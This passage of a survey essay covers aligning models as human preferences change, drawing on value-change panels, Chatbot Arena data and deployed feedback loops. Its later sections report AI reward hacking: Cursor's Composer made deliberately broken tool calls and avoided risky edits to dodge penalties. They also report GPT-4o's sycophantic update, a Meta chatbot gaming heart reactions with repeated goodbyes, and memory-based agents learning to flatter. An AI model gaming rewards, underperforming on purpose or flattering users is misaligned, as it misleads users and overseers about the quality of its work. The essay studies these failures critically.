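Neither approach handles both lessons correctly. Discounting treats a label's age as a sign that it is out of date, while preservation treats any departure from earlier behaviour as damage. Zhang and colleagues note in the COPR paper that the objective for the current task often contradicts the constraints from earlier ones, and they explicitly regard this contradiction as catastrophic forgetting. But if users have changed their minds, the model needs to learn their new preferences even though they contradict the old ones.

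LifeAlign would have the same difficulty with a reversed preference. Suppose the stored examples favour brief answers and an equal number of new ones favour detailed answers to similar questions. As the model learns the new preference, it starts to get the stored examples wrong, so their weight rises and they push it back towards brief answers. The loss is lowest when the model is indifferent between the two styles, the same useless compromise that ordinary DPO reaches on pooled data. The second part of the method would probably make this worse, because undoing an earlier lesson means moving the parameters back along a direction in which they moved before, and LifeAlign halves such changes.

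Backward transfer, a common measure of success, penalises a model for abandoning an outdated preference just as it does for losing a safety rule. Son and colleagues scored models only on current preferences, which avoids penalising useful forgetting but can miss harmful forgetting. Each of their datasets also drew its questions from the same pool in every period, so the experiments did not test whether discounting erases lessons that recent data no longer covers.

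A learner could discard old labels that recent data contradict and keep those that recent data don't mention. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) does something similar within a single conversation. If a user mentioned loving spicy food ten turns ago and now has a stomach ache, the model should stop relying on the earlier remark. Liao's method reduces the attention that the model pays to older turns, and it can do so faster when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, because corrections often reuse the same words, as in "I love X" and "I don't love X". Liao acknowledges that similarity is an imperfect sign of conflict, since a user who repeats a request also reuses its words. The method doesn't reduce attention to the developer's instructions and safety guidelines, so a user's later remarks don't weaken them.

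This exemption works because someone has decided in advance which text is permanent, but a large preference dataset doesn't mark which labels are permanent. An old label also shouldn't always be discarded when new feedback contradicts it, because some users will approve of answers that a safety rule forbids. If an assistant has stopped giving a certain kind of answer, the lack of recent complaints about such answers is no evidence that people's views of them have stayed the same.

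Chen and colleagues call the loss of a previously good behaviour "alignment forgetting" and a clash between two norms "alignment conflict". They find that most current methods address only forgetting. They suggest storing safety rules in frozen layers of the model and changeable preferences in small add-on modules as a possible remedy. Developers would then have to decide which rules to freeze, and someone would still have to revise those rules when moral standards changed.

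### Nine centuries of simulated moral change

The experiments so far involve fairly small changes, such as a new favourite drink or a different reward model. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate how moral values have changed since the 13th century. They were worried about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn present-day values, including moral mistakes, and reinforce them in their users.

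ProgressGym collects 38 gigabytes of books, legal texts, newspapers and other writing from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, it includes a smaller and a larger Llama 3 model trained on texts from that century. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. Each model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews are converted into 19 numbers that describe its values, and comparing these numbers shows how closely two models agree.

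The benchmark moves forward a century at a time. At each step, the AI system asks the model of that century for its preferences and trains on the answers. There are three tasks:

- *Follow*: the system should match the values of the current century.
- *Predict*: it also gets credit for resembling later centuries.
- *Co-evolve*: the model of people's values trains on the system's output as well as moving towards the next century. The score depends on how closely people's values then match the historical record, with extra credit for later centuries.

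In the first two tasks, the change is oblivious because history takes the same course whatever the system does. The change is reactive in the co-evolving task, where a system that reinforces old values could slow changes in the values of the simulated people it learns from.

Qiu and colleagues compared simple retraining on each century's preferences with methods that extend the recent trend and train on the forecast. They combined each with both RLHF and DPO. Where they tried both continuing from the previous century's system and starting again from the original one, the table shows the better result:

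| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Co-evolve, RLHF | Co-evolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First-order forecast | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order forecast | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

With DPO, forecasting did not help even in the task designed to reward it. With RLHF, the second-order forecast did best in both the following and predicting tasks, but forecasting failed completely in the co-evolving task because training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Starting again each century, the equivalent of a restart in bandit theory, had no consistent advantage. In the following task, it raised the score of simple retraining from 3.6 to 4.3 with RLHF but lowered it slightly with DPO.

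Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive. The score for following can be at most 9, one point per century. The main comparison doesn't include a system that never updates, so it is hard to tell how much of a score of 7 comes from following change and how much from values that all the centuries share.

The simulated people are also poor substitutes for real ones. Qiu and colleagues report that the historical models have limited ability to reflect the trends in their period's values. Each began as a modern language model trained on a great deal of recent writing, which its later training on old texts had to overcome. The old texts are overwhelmingly in English, and those from the early centuries can represent only the small part of the population that wrote. The scoring of the last two tasks also treats the later centuries' values as better, a moral judgment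 that the data can't justify.

Qiu and colleagues released the texts, the models and a public leaderboard so that others could add methods and tasks. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still saw no benchmark dedicated to continual alignment with conflicting norms. They described the test suites that accompany COPR as small and not yet widely used.

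## Measurements of change in human judgments and values

People's answers change at very different speeds depending on the question. Visitors to a chatbot website became noticeably harder to please within months, while most adults give much the same answers about politics, religion and family for years. Bandit theory summarizes all change in a single drift rate, so a developer applying it needs to know which judgments the feedback contains and how fast they change.

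### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights, so any change in the verdicts on a pair should come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site runs the models.

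The table shows the average change per month for the same pair of models, in percentage points:

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of votes that pick a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Only 17.1% of all votes were "both are bad", so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The estimate combines many short comparisons, because half the votes are on pairs that visitors judged over about two months or less. For the few pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

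In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by up to nine points, but the site had few votes and few models then. The 2024 figure averages over many pairs of models, so it could hide changes that cancel out.

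This trend uses up the variation budget without changing which option is best, as the shared moods did in the earlier bandit example. A system that learned only from comparisons would not detect it.

### Whether the voters changed

Chen and colleagues assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below some threshold. Rejections can then rise because voters become pickier, either raising their threshold or looking more closely and noticing more flaws. Rejections can also rise because prompts become harder or because the site changes how it runs the models or displays their answers.

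The voting records don't include the prompts, but they include their language, length and difficulty ratings. After adjusting for these, the rise is about 1.6 points a month, and on easy English prompts alone it is still 1.3. For models whose answers stayed about the same length, which suggests that the site hadn't altered their settings, the rise is 1.16. Comparing votes only within periods when the voting page didn't change gives a rise of 1.03 to 2.61 points, depending on how finely one divides the periods.

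Prompts could still have become harder in unrecorded ways, since all the adjustments together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. But if the unrecorded features changed in the same way as the recorded ones, they would have to explain about twelve times as much variation to account for the whole trend.

The strongest evidence that people changed comes from voters who returned. Chen and colleagues compared each voter's verdicts over time and found that rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters active for at least a month. When they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68. The site identifies voters by network address, so some voters may be several people sharing a household or office.

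New voters were also pickier. Their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be a rejection for each month later they arrived. The average therefore rose both because existing voters changed and because newcomers had higher standards.

Experience with better AI would explain both trends, but the effect would have to be slow, because voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. The voting records don't include what other AI systems people had used. The average quality of the models on the site also rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. If better models did raise people's standards, AI developers caused part of the drift they now have to follow.

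### Correcting for the shared change

If a developer had tracked the approval of 18 frequently judged models separately, 17 of them would have appeared to get worse, although none had changed. Chen and colleagues found a way to remove most of this false decline. For each model, they did the following:

1. Estimate how much harsher voters became each month, using only pairs that don't include this model.
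2. Subtract that month's estimate from the rejection rate for the model's own pairs.
3. Measure the remaining trend.

The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a clear downward trend. The correction for each model uses only other models' votes, so the result is good evidence that the models shared most of the drift.

A developer could do the same by keeping an old, unchanged model in the tests and asking users whether its answers are acceptable. Suppose approval of the current assistant falls from 80% to 75% in a month. If approval of the unchanged model also falls by five points, users' standards have probably risen. If approval of the unchanged model stays the same, the developer should look for a fault in the current assistant.

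The correction helps show whether a product has deteriorated, but users who reject the product's answers are still dissatisfied, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures. On Arena as a whole, the models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% of all votes in the first month to 20.6% in the last, because users' standards had risen roughly as fast as the models had improved.

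### Second thoughts after two days

People can also change their judgment of a single answer after they use it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens. It prompts them again when they open an email on the same topic that shares many words with the conversation, because they may have acted on the advice by then. Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

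| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

For every quality, most revisions were unfavourable. Trust is the only quality with a p-value below 0.05, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

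The p-values also suggest that a few people produced much of the pattern. If the 29 lowered clarity ratings were independent, such a one-sided result would have a p-value below one in 100 million. The reported p-value is 0.068, which the same test gives when four people all lower their ratings. The analysis apparently compared people rather than individual ratings, which is appropriate, but eight people are too few to estimate how often users in general have second thoughts.

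The study had no comparison group that rated conversations again without receiving a related email, so even a consistent fall in ratings could have causes other than the email. First ratings near the top of a five-point scale have more room to fall than to rise, and repeated questions can make people more critical. One participant said the surveys had drawn their attention to the chatbot's habit of agreeing with them.

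The interviews are more informative because they show how a first rating can be wrong. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

Neither case is preference drift. The first participant wanted correct information throughout and only later learned that the answer was wrong. Discounting old ratings wouldn't help, because the second rating is a better measurement of the same answer. To get the second rating, a developer has to ask again and accept the delay.

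### Settled dispositions and active updating

Studying deeper values requires panels, surveys that question the same people repeatedly over years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used American panels to compare two models of how people answer. If yₜ is a person's answer in survey t and eₜ is whatever affects it at that moment, the models are

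active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

settled disposition: yₜ = U + eₜ

Active updating means that each change in a person's answer becomes the starting point for the next answer, whereas a settled disposition means that the person has a fixed tendency U and events move the answer away from it only temporarily.

A learner should forget old feedback quickly under the active updating model, because the latest answer makes all earlier ones redundant. But under the settled disposition model it should average all the answers, since one from four years ago is as informative as one from two years ago.

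Kiley and Vaisey tested whether people actively update their views or have settled dispositions, using 183 questions that people answered three times, two years apart. They predicted the third answer from the first two and measured the second answer's share of the weight. A settled disposition implies a share of 0.5, and active updating raises it towards 1. Most shares were between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the questions showed no evidence of updating.

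Of 2,259 people asked whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third survey. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have made a lasting change. This share was below 1% for most of the survey questions and never above 5%.

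Gay rights were an exception. All six questions on the subject showed updating between 2006 and 2014, when leading American politicians were changing their positions. Updating was strongest for confidence in the executive branch, but the presidency changed hands during the study, so people were judging a different administration. Ratings of an assistant could shift in the same way after a new release, even if users still wanted the same things.

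The method can't distinguish errors in people's answers from temporary changes, so it makes dispositions seem more settled than they are. It also can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers equally. If Arena's voters had rated the same answers every year and had all become stricter by the same amount, the method would have classified them as settled.

### How much people change

Later work measured the size of lasting changes. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels and found that lasting change continues in adulthood. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, note that this hardly contradicts the earlier results. Lersch found evidence of change on 297 of 428 questions, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

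On a yes-or-no question that divides people equally, 0.07 standard deviations is 3.5 percentage points. Arena's rejection rate rose by about that much in two months. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes lasting changes in individuals and the second describes a trend in votes, but it gives an idea of the difference in speed.

Edelmann and colleagues analysed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. For each question, they fitted a straight line to every person's answers over time and divided the variation into three parts:

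- *Differences between people* typically accounted for 55% to 70%.
- *Lasting change within people* typically accounted for 3% to 8%.
- *Temporary fluctuation and error* typically accounted for 22% to 37%.

With fluctuation and error excluded, change within people made up 9.4% of the variation for the median question and at most 26% for any question, and differences between people made up the rest. Changes that later reverse count as fluctuation because the straight lines miss them. If preferences about answers resemble these attitudes, an assistant would gain much more from learning who a user is than from tracking how that user changes.

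### Ageing and generations

Psychologists often measure values with Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten broad goals, such as security, hedonism, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and self-direction. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They measured whether the people who cared most about a value in one survey still did in a later one. The average correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

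Most of the disagreement between consecutive surveys, which correlate at 0.53 after one to three years, must be error or temporary fluctuation. If each survey's changes had persisted and new ones had been added to them, as in the active updating model, six steps of 0.53 would have left a correlation of only about 0.02 after 12 years, far below the observed 0.44. If every survey contains the same amount of noise, the underlying values have a correlation of about 0.83 over the additional ten years (0.44 divided by 0.53).

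Young adults changed most. In 2008, people born from 1980 onwards valued an exciting life much more than those born before 1946. In Leijen and colleagues' model, this gap shrank from 0.98 to about 0.33 points in 12 years, mainly because the younger group came to care less about excitement. The younger group had only 106 members, so the exact figures are uncertain. Younger generations also valued hedonism more, but no generation changed its view of hedonism during the study.

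Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel but included 10,860 people. They found similar differences between younger and older adults but attributed most of them to ageing, whereas Leijen and colleagues attributed them to generations. The data can't fully separate these explanations because a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old in 2010 differ in both age and generation. Following them for 11 years shows how each changes, but those changes could come from growing older or from events in those years.

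About half of the variation in the Dutch answers was within people, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite as evidence of change. But individual trends over time explained only about 1% to 2% of the total variation, so most of the within-person variation was probably fluctuation too.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's values in two German panels, lasting 18 and 26 years, kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. An assistant should therefore be more cautious about relying on old answers from a 20-year-old user than from a 50-year-old, although the study followed people only into their forties and so gives little evidence about later life.

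### Change through replacement

A population's values can change without any individual changing their mind, because young adults replace people who die. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40% of American adults supported a ban on interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later the view was so rare that a major survey dropped the question. Suppose 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people reach adulthood, and that 70% of the new adults approve of something that 30% of those who died approved of. If nobody changes their mind, approval rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, about a twenty-fifth of the rate at which rejections rose on Arena.

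The World Values Survey has asked people about their values in more than 120 societies since 1981. It generally questions different people each time, so it can show how a generation's average changes but not which individuals changed. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) used the survey's data on 56 questions in eight countries and found that more of the change on sensitive topics came from new generations replacing old ones than it did on less sensitive topics. One possible reason is that people seldom hear arguments against views they don't discuss.

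Other researchers find more change within generations. *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* reports that postmaterialist values, which put self-expression and participation ahead of economic and physical security, changed significantly within every generation in Western Europe. *The malleability of cultural values* uses both panels and repeated surveys of different people to argue that individuals in Western societies change their values substantially.

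Part of this disagreement may come from the methods. The test for settled dispositions does not detect a shift that moves everyone equally, although such a shift is easy to see in a generation's average. When people change in opposite directions, their changes can cancel out in that average. The same attitude could therefore look settled by one method and changeable by the other.

How a developer should treat old feedback also depends on whether people's values change or people with different values replace them. If each user's values stay the same, an assistant that remembers individuals can keep its old notes and only has to learn about new users. Discounting old ratings would shift a model trained on everyone's feedback towards the new users' views and away from those of long-standing users, who still want what they wanted before.

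### Following a population and following a person

Treating the Arena trend as drift in a two-arm problem illustrates how much the supply of feedback matters. With constants omitted, the formula for the worst-case loss per round is (Kv)^(1/3), where K is the number of arms and v is the drift rate per vote. Arena collected about 1.26 million votes over 15 months, or 84,000 a month. If approval changes by 0.0171 a month, v is about 0.0000002, and the formula gives a loss of about 0.0074 per round. The slightly steeper trend of 2024 gives 0.0077.

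If a single user's standards change at the same speed and the user gives ten ratings a month, the drift per rating is 8,400 times as large and the loss is about 0.15, twenty times as large. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for how much old data to keep when estimating the approval of one style, assuming that all the ratings concern that style.

| Source of feedback | Ratings a month | Drift per rating | Loss per round | Best window |
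|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 84,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.0074 | 18,200 ratings, or about a week |
| 100 similar users | 1,000 | 0.000017 | 0.032 | 950 ratings, or about a month |
| One user | 10 | 0.0017 | 0.15 | 44 ratings, or over four months |

A population is thus easier to track than a person because it changes less between ratings. For a single user, the assistant has to rely on ratings that are months old, and even with those it has only 44.

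The ratio between the losses is more meaningful than the losses themselves, because the formula describes the worst case and the Arena trend did not change the models' ranking in 2024. It is reasonable to assume that individuals change about as fast as the population here, since the same voters' rejections rose by 1.90 points a month.

Deeper values change more slowly, which partly makes up for scarce feedback. If one user's approval drifts by 3.5 points in ten years, then with ten ratings a month the best window is five and a half years and the loss is about 0.04. An assistant could therefore keep what a user said about their values for much longer than what they said about its answers. However, few users would rate ten answers a month that concern their values.

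Pooling feedback from many people tracks their average preference, which may suit few of them. A developer could use everyone's ratings to estimate shared changes and each user's own history to estimate how that user differs from the average. The frozen-model correction similarly uses votes on other models to estimate a change that affects them all. Pooled ratings would help track rising standards, but not changes peculiar to one person, such as Kate's switch from tea to coffee in the earlier example.

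## Deployed systems that train on user feedback

Some companies train models on the reactions of live users and release the updated models to those same users within days or even hours. The lower bound implies that a learner needs a lot of feedback per unit of preference change, and this practice provides far more than a survey could. But the failures these companies have described most fully came from wrong rewards, which the models followed closely, rather than from slow tracking.

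### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a programming tool whose AI model, Composer, edits code and runs commands for its users. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer on users' responses:

1. Release a version of the model and collect billions of tokens of interactions with it.
2. Turn users' responses into rewards.
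3. Calculate how to adjust all the model's weights, and update them.
4. Run a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that the new version isn't significantly worse.
5. If it passes, release it and start again.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the model being trained or a nearly identical one. Old ratings become less useful here because the model has changed, even if users still want the same things.

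In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are a company's figures for its own product, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first figure is also ambiguous, because edits would persist more often whether the model wrote better code or attempted only easy changes.

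One problem Cursor found was that Composer avoided difficult work. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the training process originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A valid attempt that succeeds with probability p has an average reward of 2p − 1, while a discarded attempt counts as 0. A broken call therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below ½. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so a valid attempt with any chance of success has a higher average reward than a broken call.

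The other problem was harder to fix. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, so Cursor couldn't treat them all as failures. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for programming, where people soon notice that their code doesn't work. A fast training loop lets a company release a fix within hours. But someone has to notice the fault first, and users are less likely to report one they enjoy.

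### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be clearly more sycophantic than the old one. Besides flattering users, it encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

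OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which flattery may raise.

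OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On Cursor's schedule, a model could have been updated about ten more times in those two days.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure of what users want, but it takes longer to observe, and the delay increases regret. The company also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

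In both Cursor's and OpenAI's cases, the measured reward diverged from what users wanted. Cursor's cases are clearer because no programmer wants a broken tool call. Many people did like the new GPT-4o at first, so calling its reward wrong means considering more than their immediate reaction.

### Why faster tracking can make things worse

Option a helps people by u(a) on average, and its measured reward has an error of b(a). The learner observes u(a) + b(a), plus noise that averages out. A learner with low dynamic regret soon settles on the option with the highest u(a) + b(a), which may not be the one with the highest u(a).

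Suppose candid answers help 70% of users but get a thumbs-up from only 60%, while flattering answers help 50% and get a thumbs-up from 65%. Neither set of rates ever changes. An assistant starts out candid and at some point switches to flattery. Over a million answers:

| Assistant | Dynamic regret in thumbs-up | Users it fails to help, compared with constant candour |
|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 50,000 | 0 |
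| Switches after 500,000 answers | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Switches after 5,000 answers | 250 | 199,000 |

The algorithm that tracks thumbs-up ratings most closely is the worst for users. Collecting ratings faster helps against drift, but here it would only make the switch happen sooner. Discounting older ratings doesn't help either, because the newest ones are just as misleading.

A live experiment at Meta comes close to isolating this kind of error. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's answer with a heart, which happened for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three otherwise identical chatbots, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

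| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The most heavily trained chatbot started ending conversations for no reason and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Since all three versions ran at the same time, a change in users' tastes can't explain the differences.

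Before the experiment, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier chatbots. But none of those chatbots had trained directly on hearts, so none had learned to exploit the difference between earning a heart and being useful. The experiment also suggests that developers can limit the damage from a flawed reward by giving it less weight, since the version with a weight of 0.1 earned more hearts without the repetitive goodbyes.

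### Lessons from polite users

An update can also do lasting damage when the next round of data comes from the updated model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this in 127 runs, lasting from 14 days to a year, on online shopping and customer service tasks. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted.

One judge was a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction. An early version counted polite thanks as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes for two weeks. Those four then declined, apparently because they had too few lessons, although the lessons remained accurate.

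In the customer service tasks, the judge read customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Reading reactions more accurately can't solve this, because the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked.

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final result. Some of the causation may run in the other direction, since a model that is getting worse produces more failures for the judge to accept by mistake. This is also how a small error can grow when a model keeps learning from its own attempts.

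### An error that outlived its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a less harmful example, in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as in ChatGPT's other answers.

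The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. Some of the models' own answers then became training data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had removed the faulty reward and filtered its training data by then, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

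A new model generation therefore doesn't clear out old mistakes as a restart does, if it trains on what its predecessors wrote.

### The case for never ceasing to learn

Despite such failures, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning. Their argument concerns what they call measurable deployment, in which a system can't find a perfect policy with the resources it has but continues to receive rewards. If every policy within reach is inadequate in some situation that will eventually arise, a system that stops learning gives up performance it could have had. They list four reasons why a deployed system's situation keeps changing:

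- *Its own actions*: a recommender system changes its users' tastes.
- *Outside changes*: demand varies by season, and hardware wears out.
- *New goals*: regulations and the priorities of the people in charge change.
- *New situations*: some cases never came up in training.

The standard guarantees exclude reactive change. When the people in charge change what they want, a person often has to rewrite the reward, because the system can't discover the change from its old reward.

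Behdin and colleagues cite the ride service Lyft, which in 2021 began updating its method of matching drivers to riders from live results. Lyft reported over $30 million in additional annual revenue and shorter waits for riders. They also cite Cursor Tab, which suggests code as people type and has a training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

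Behdin and colleagues accept that companies already practise a form of continual learning when they retrain their models periodically, but they want the system itself to decide when and how to update. They answer the objection that developers can test a fixed system more thoroughly by pointing out that a fixed system can also become unsafe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring with a fallback policy ready. OpenAI's rollback supports this recommendation, though people had to decide that the rewarded behaviour was wrong.

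The argument depends most on its own stated condition that the reward can be trusted. Its examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates. A company can count clicks reliably, but that doesn't make them a reliable measure of what people want. A completed Lyft ride is close to what both the rider and the driver wanted. A thumbs-up on medical or personal advice is much weaker evidence that the advice was good, so the case for continual learning is weaker there too.

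### Learning through memory

A developer can also leave the model's weights frozen and let it write notes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this in July 2026 on 97 simulated customer service tasks at a bank. After each task, the agent could store a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and look it up later. All versions could also search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. Each agent tried every task four times:

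| Agent | No memory | Learns whether it succeeded | Also sees the right actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The notes were also useful to a different model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of its attempts with notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral Large's. This gives memory an advantage over weight updates, since a company can replace its model and keep what the old one learned. People can also read and delete a bad note, whereas OpenAI needed an investigation to find out where the goblins came from.

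However, the gains come from repeating the same tasks. On the first attempt at each task, agents with memory did about as well as agents without it, even though the agents with memory already had notes from many other tasks. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback was always correct, and the bank's policies never changed. The agents were told not to weaken a verified rule, so if a policy had changed, an agent could usually only have added a separate note about the conflict and left the memory system to reconcile the note with the rule.

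In November 2026, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, compared both approaches on long streams of different but related tasks. A simulated user rated each result once. The table shows the average gain over an unchanged Gemma model, in points out of 100:

| Method | What it updates | AI research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Written skills | −1.1 | −6.5 |
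| CASCADE | Stored examples | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights | +10.7 | +4.5 |

The memory methods levelled off early or got worse when stored advice didn't fit the current task. Tan and colleagues used small models, which often failed to read the stored skills or carry them out, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

After the user rates a result, their own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, has the agent make seven more attempts at the task in isolated copies of the original files. A frozen copy of the starting model turns the user's feedback into a scoring guide and grades these attempts, and training favours the higher-scoring ones. The agent can therefore explore without giving the user a worse answer, which a bandit learner can't do.

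They also analyse errors in the grades. An error that affects all seven attempts equally does no harm, because only differences between attempts matter. If the remaining errors are at most ε, picking the attempt with the highest grade loses at most 2ε on average compared with picking the best one. This is more reassuring for a grader that is too generous to every attempt than for one that rewards flattery, which would overrate only the flattering attempts.

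Freezing the weights doesn't remove errors in the reward either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent can turn a trick that worked under particular conditions into a general habit by storing its highly rated interactions and imitating them later. In one experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), several language models never behaved unsafely without memory, but began to when they could consult records of past successes and failures. An agent that keeps notes on which answers earned a thumbs-up could learn to flatter without any change to its weights.

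### Revising a written standard

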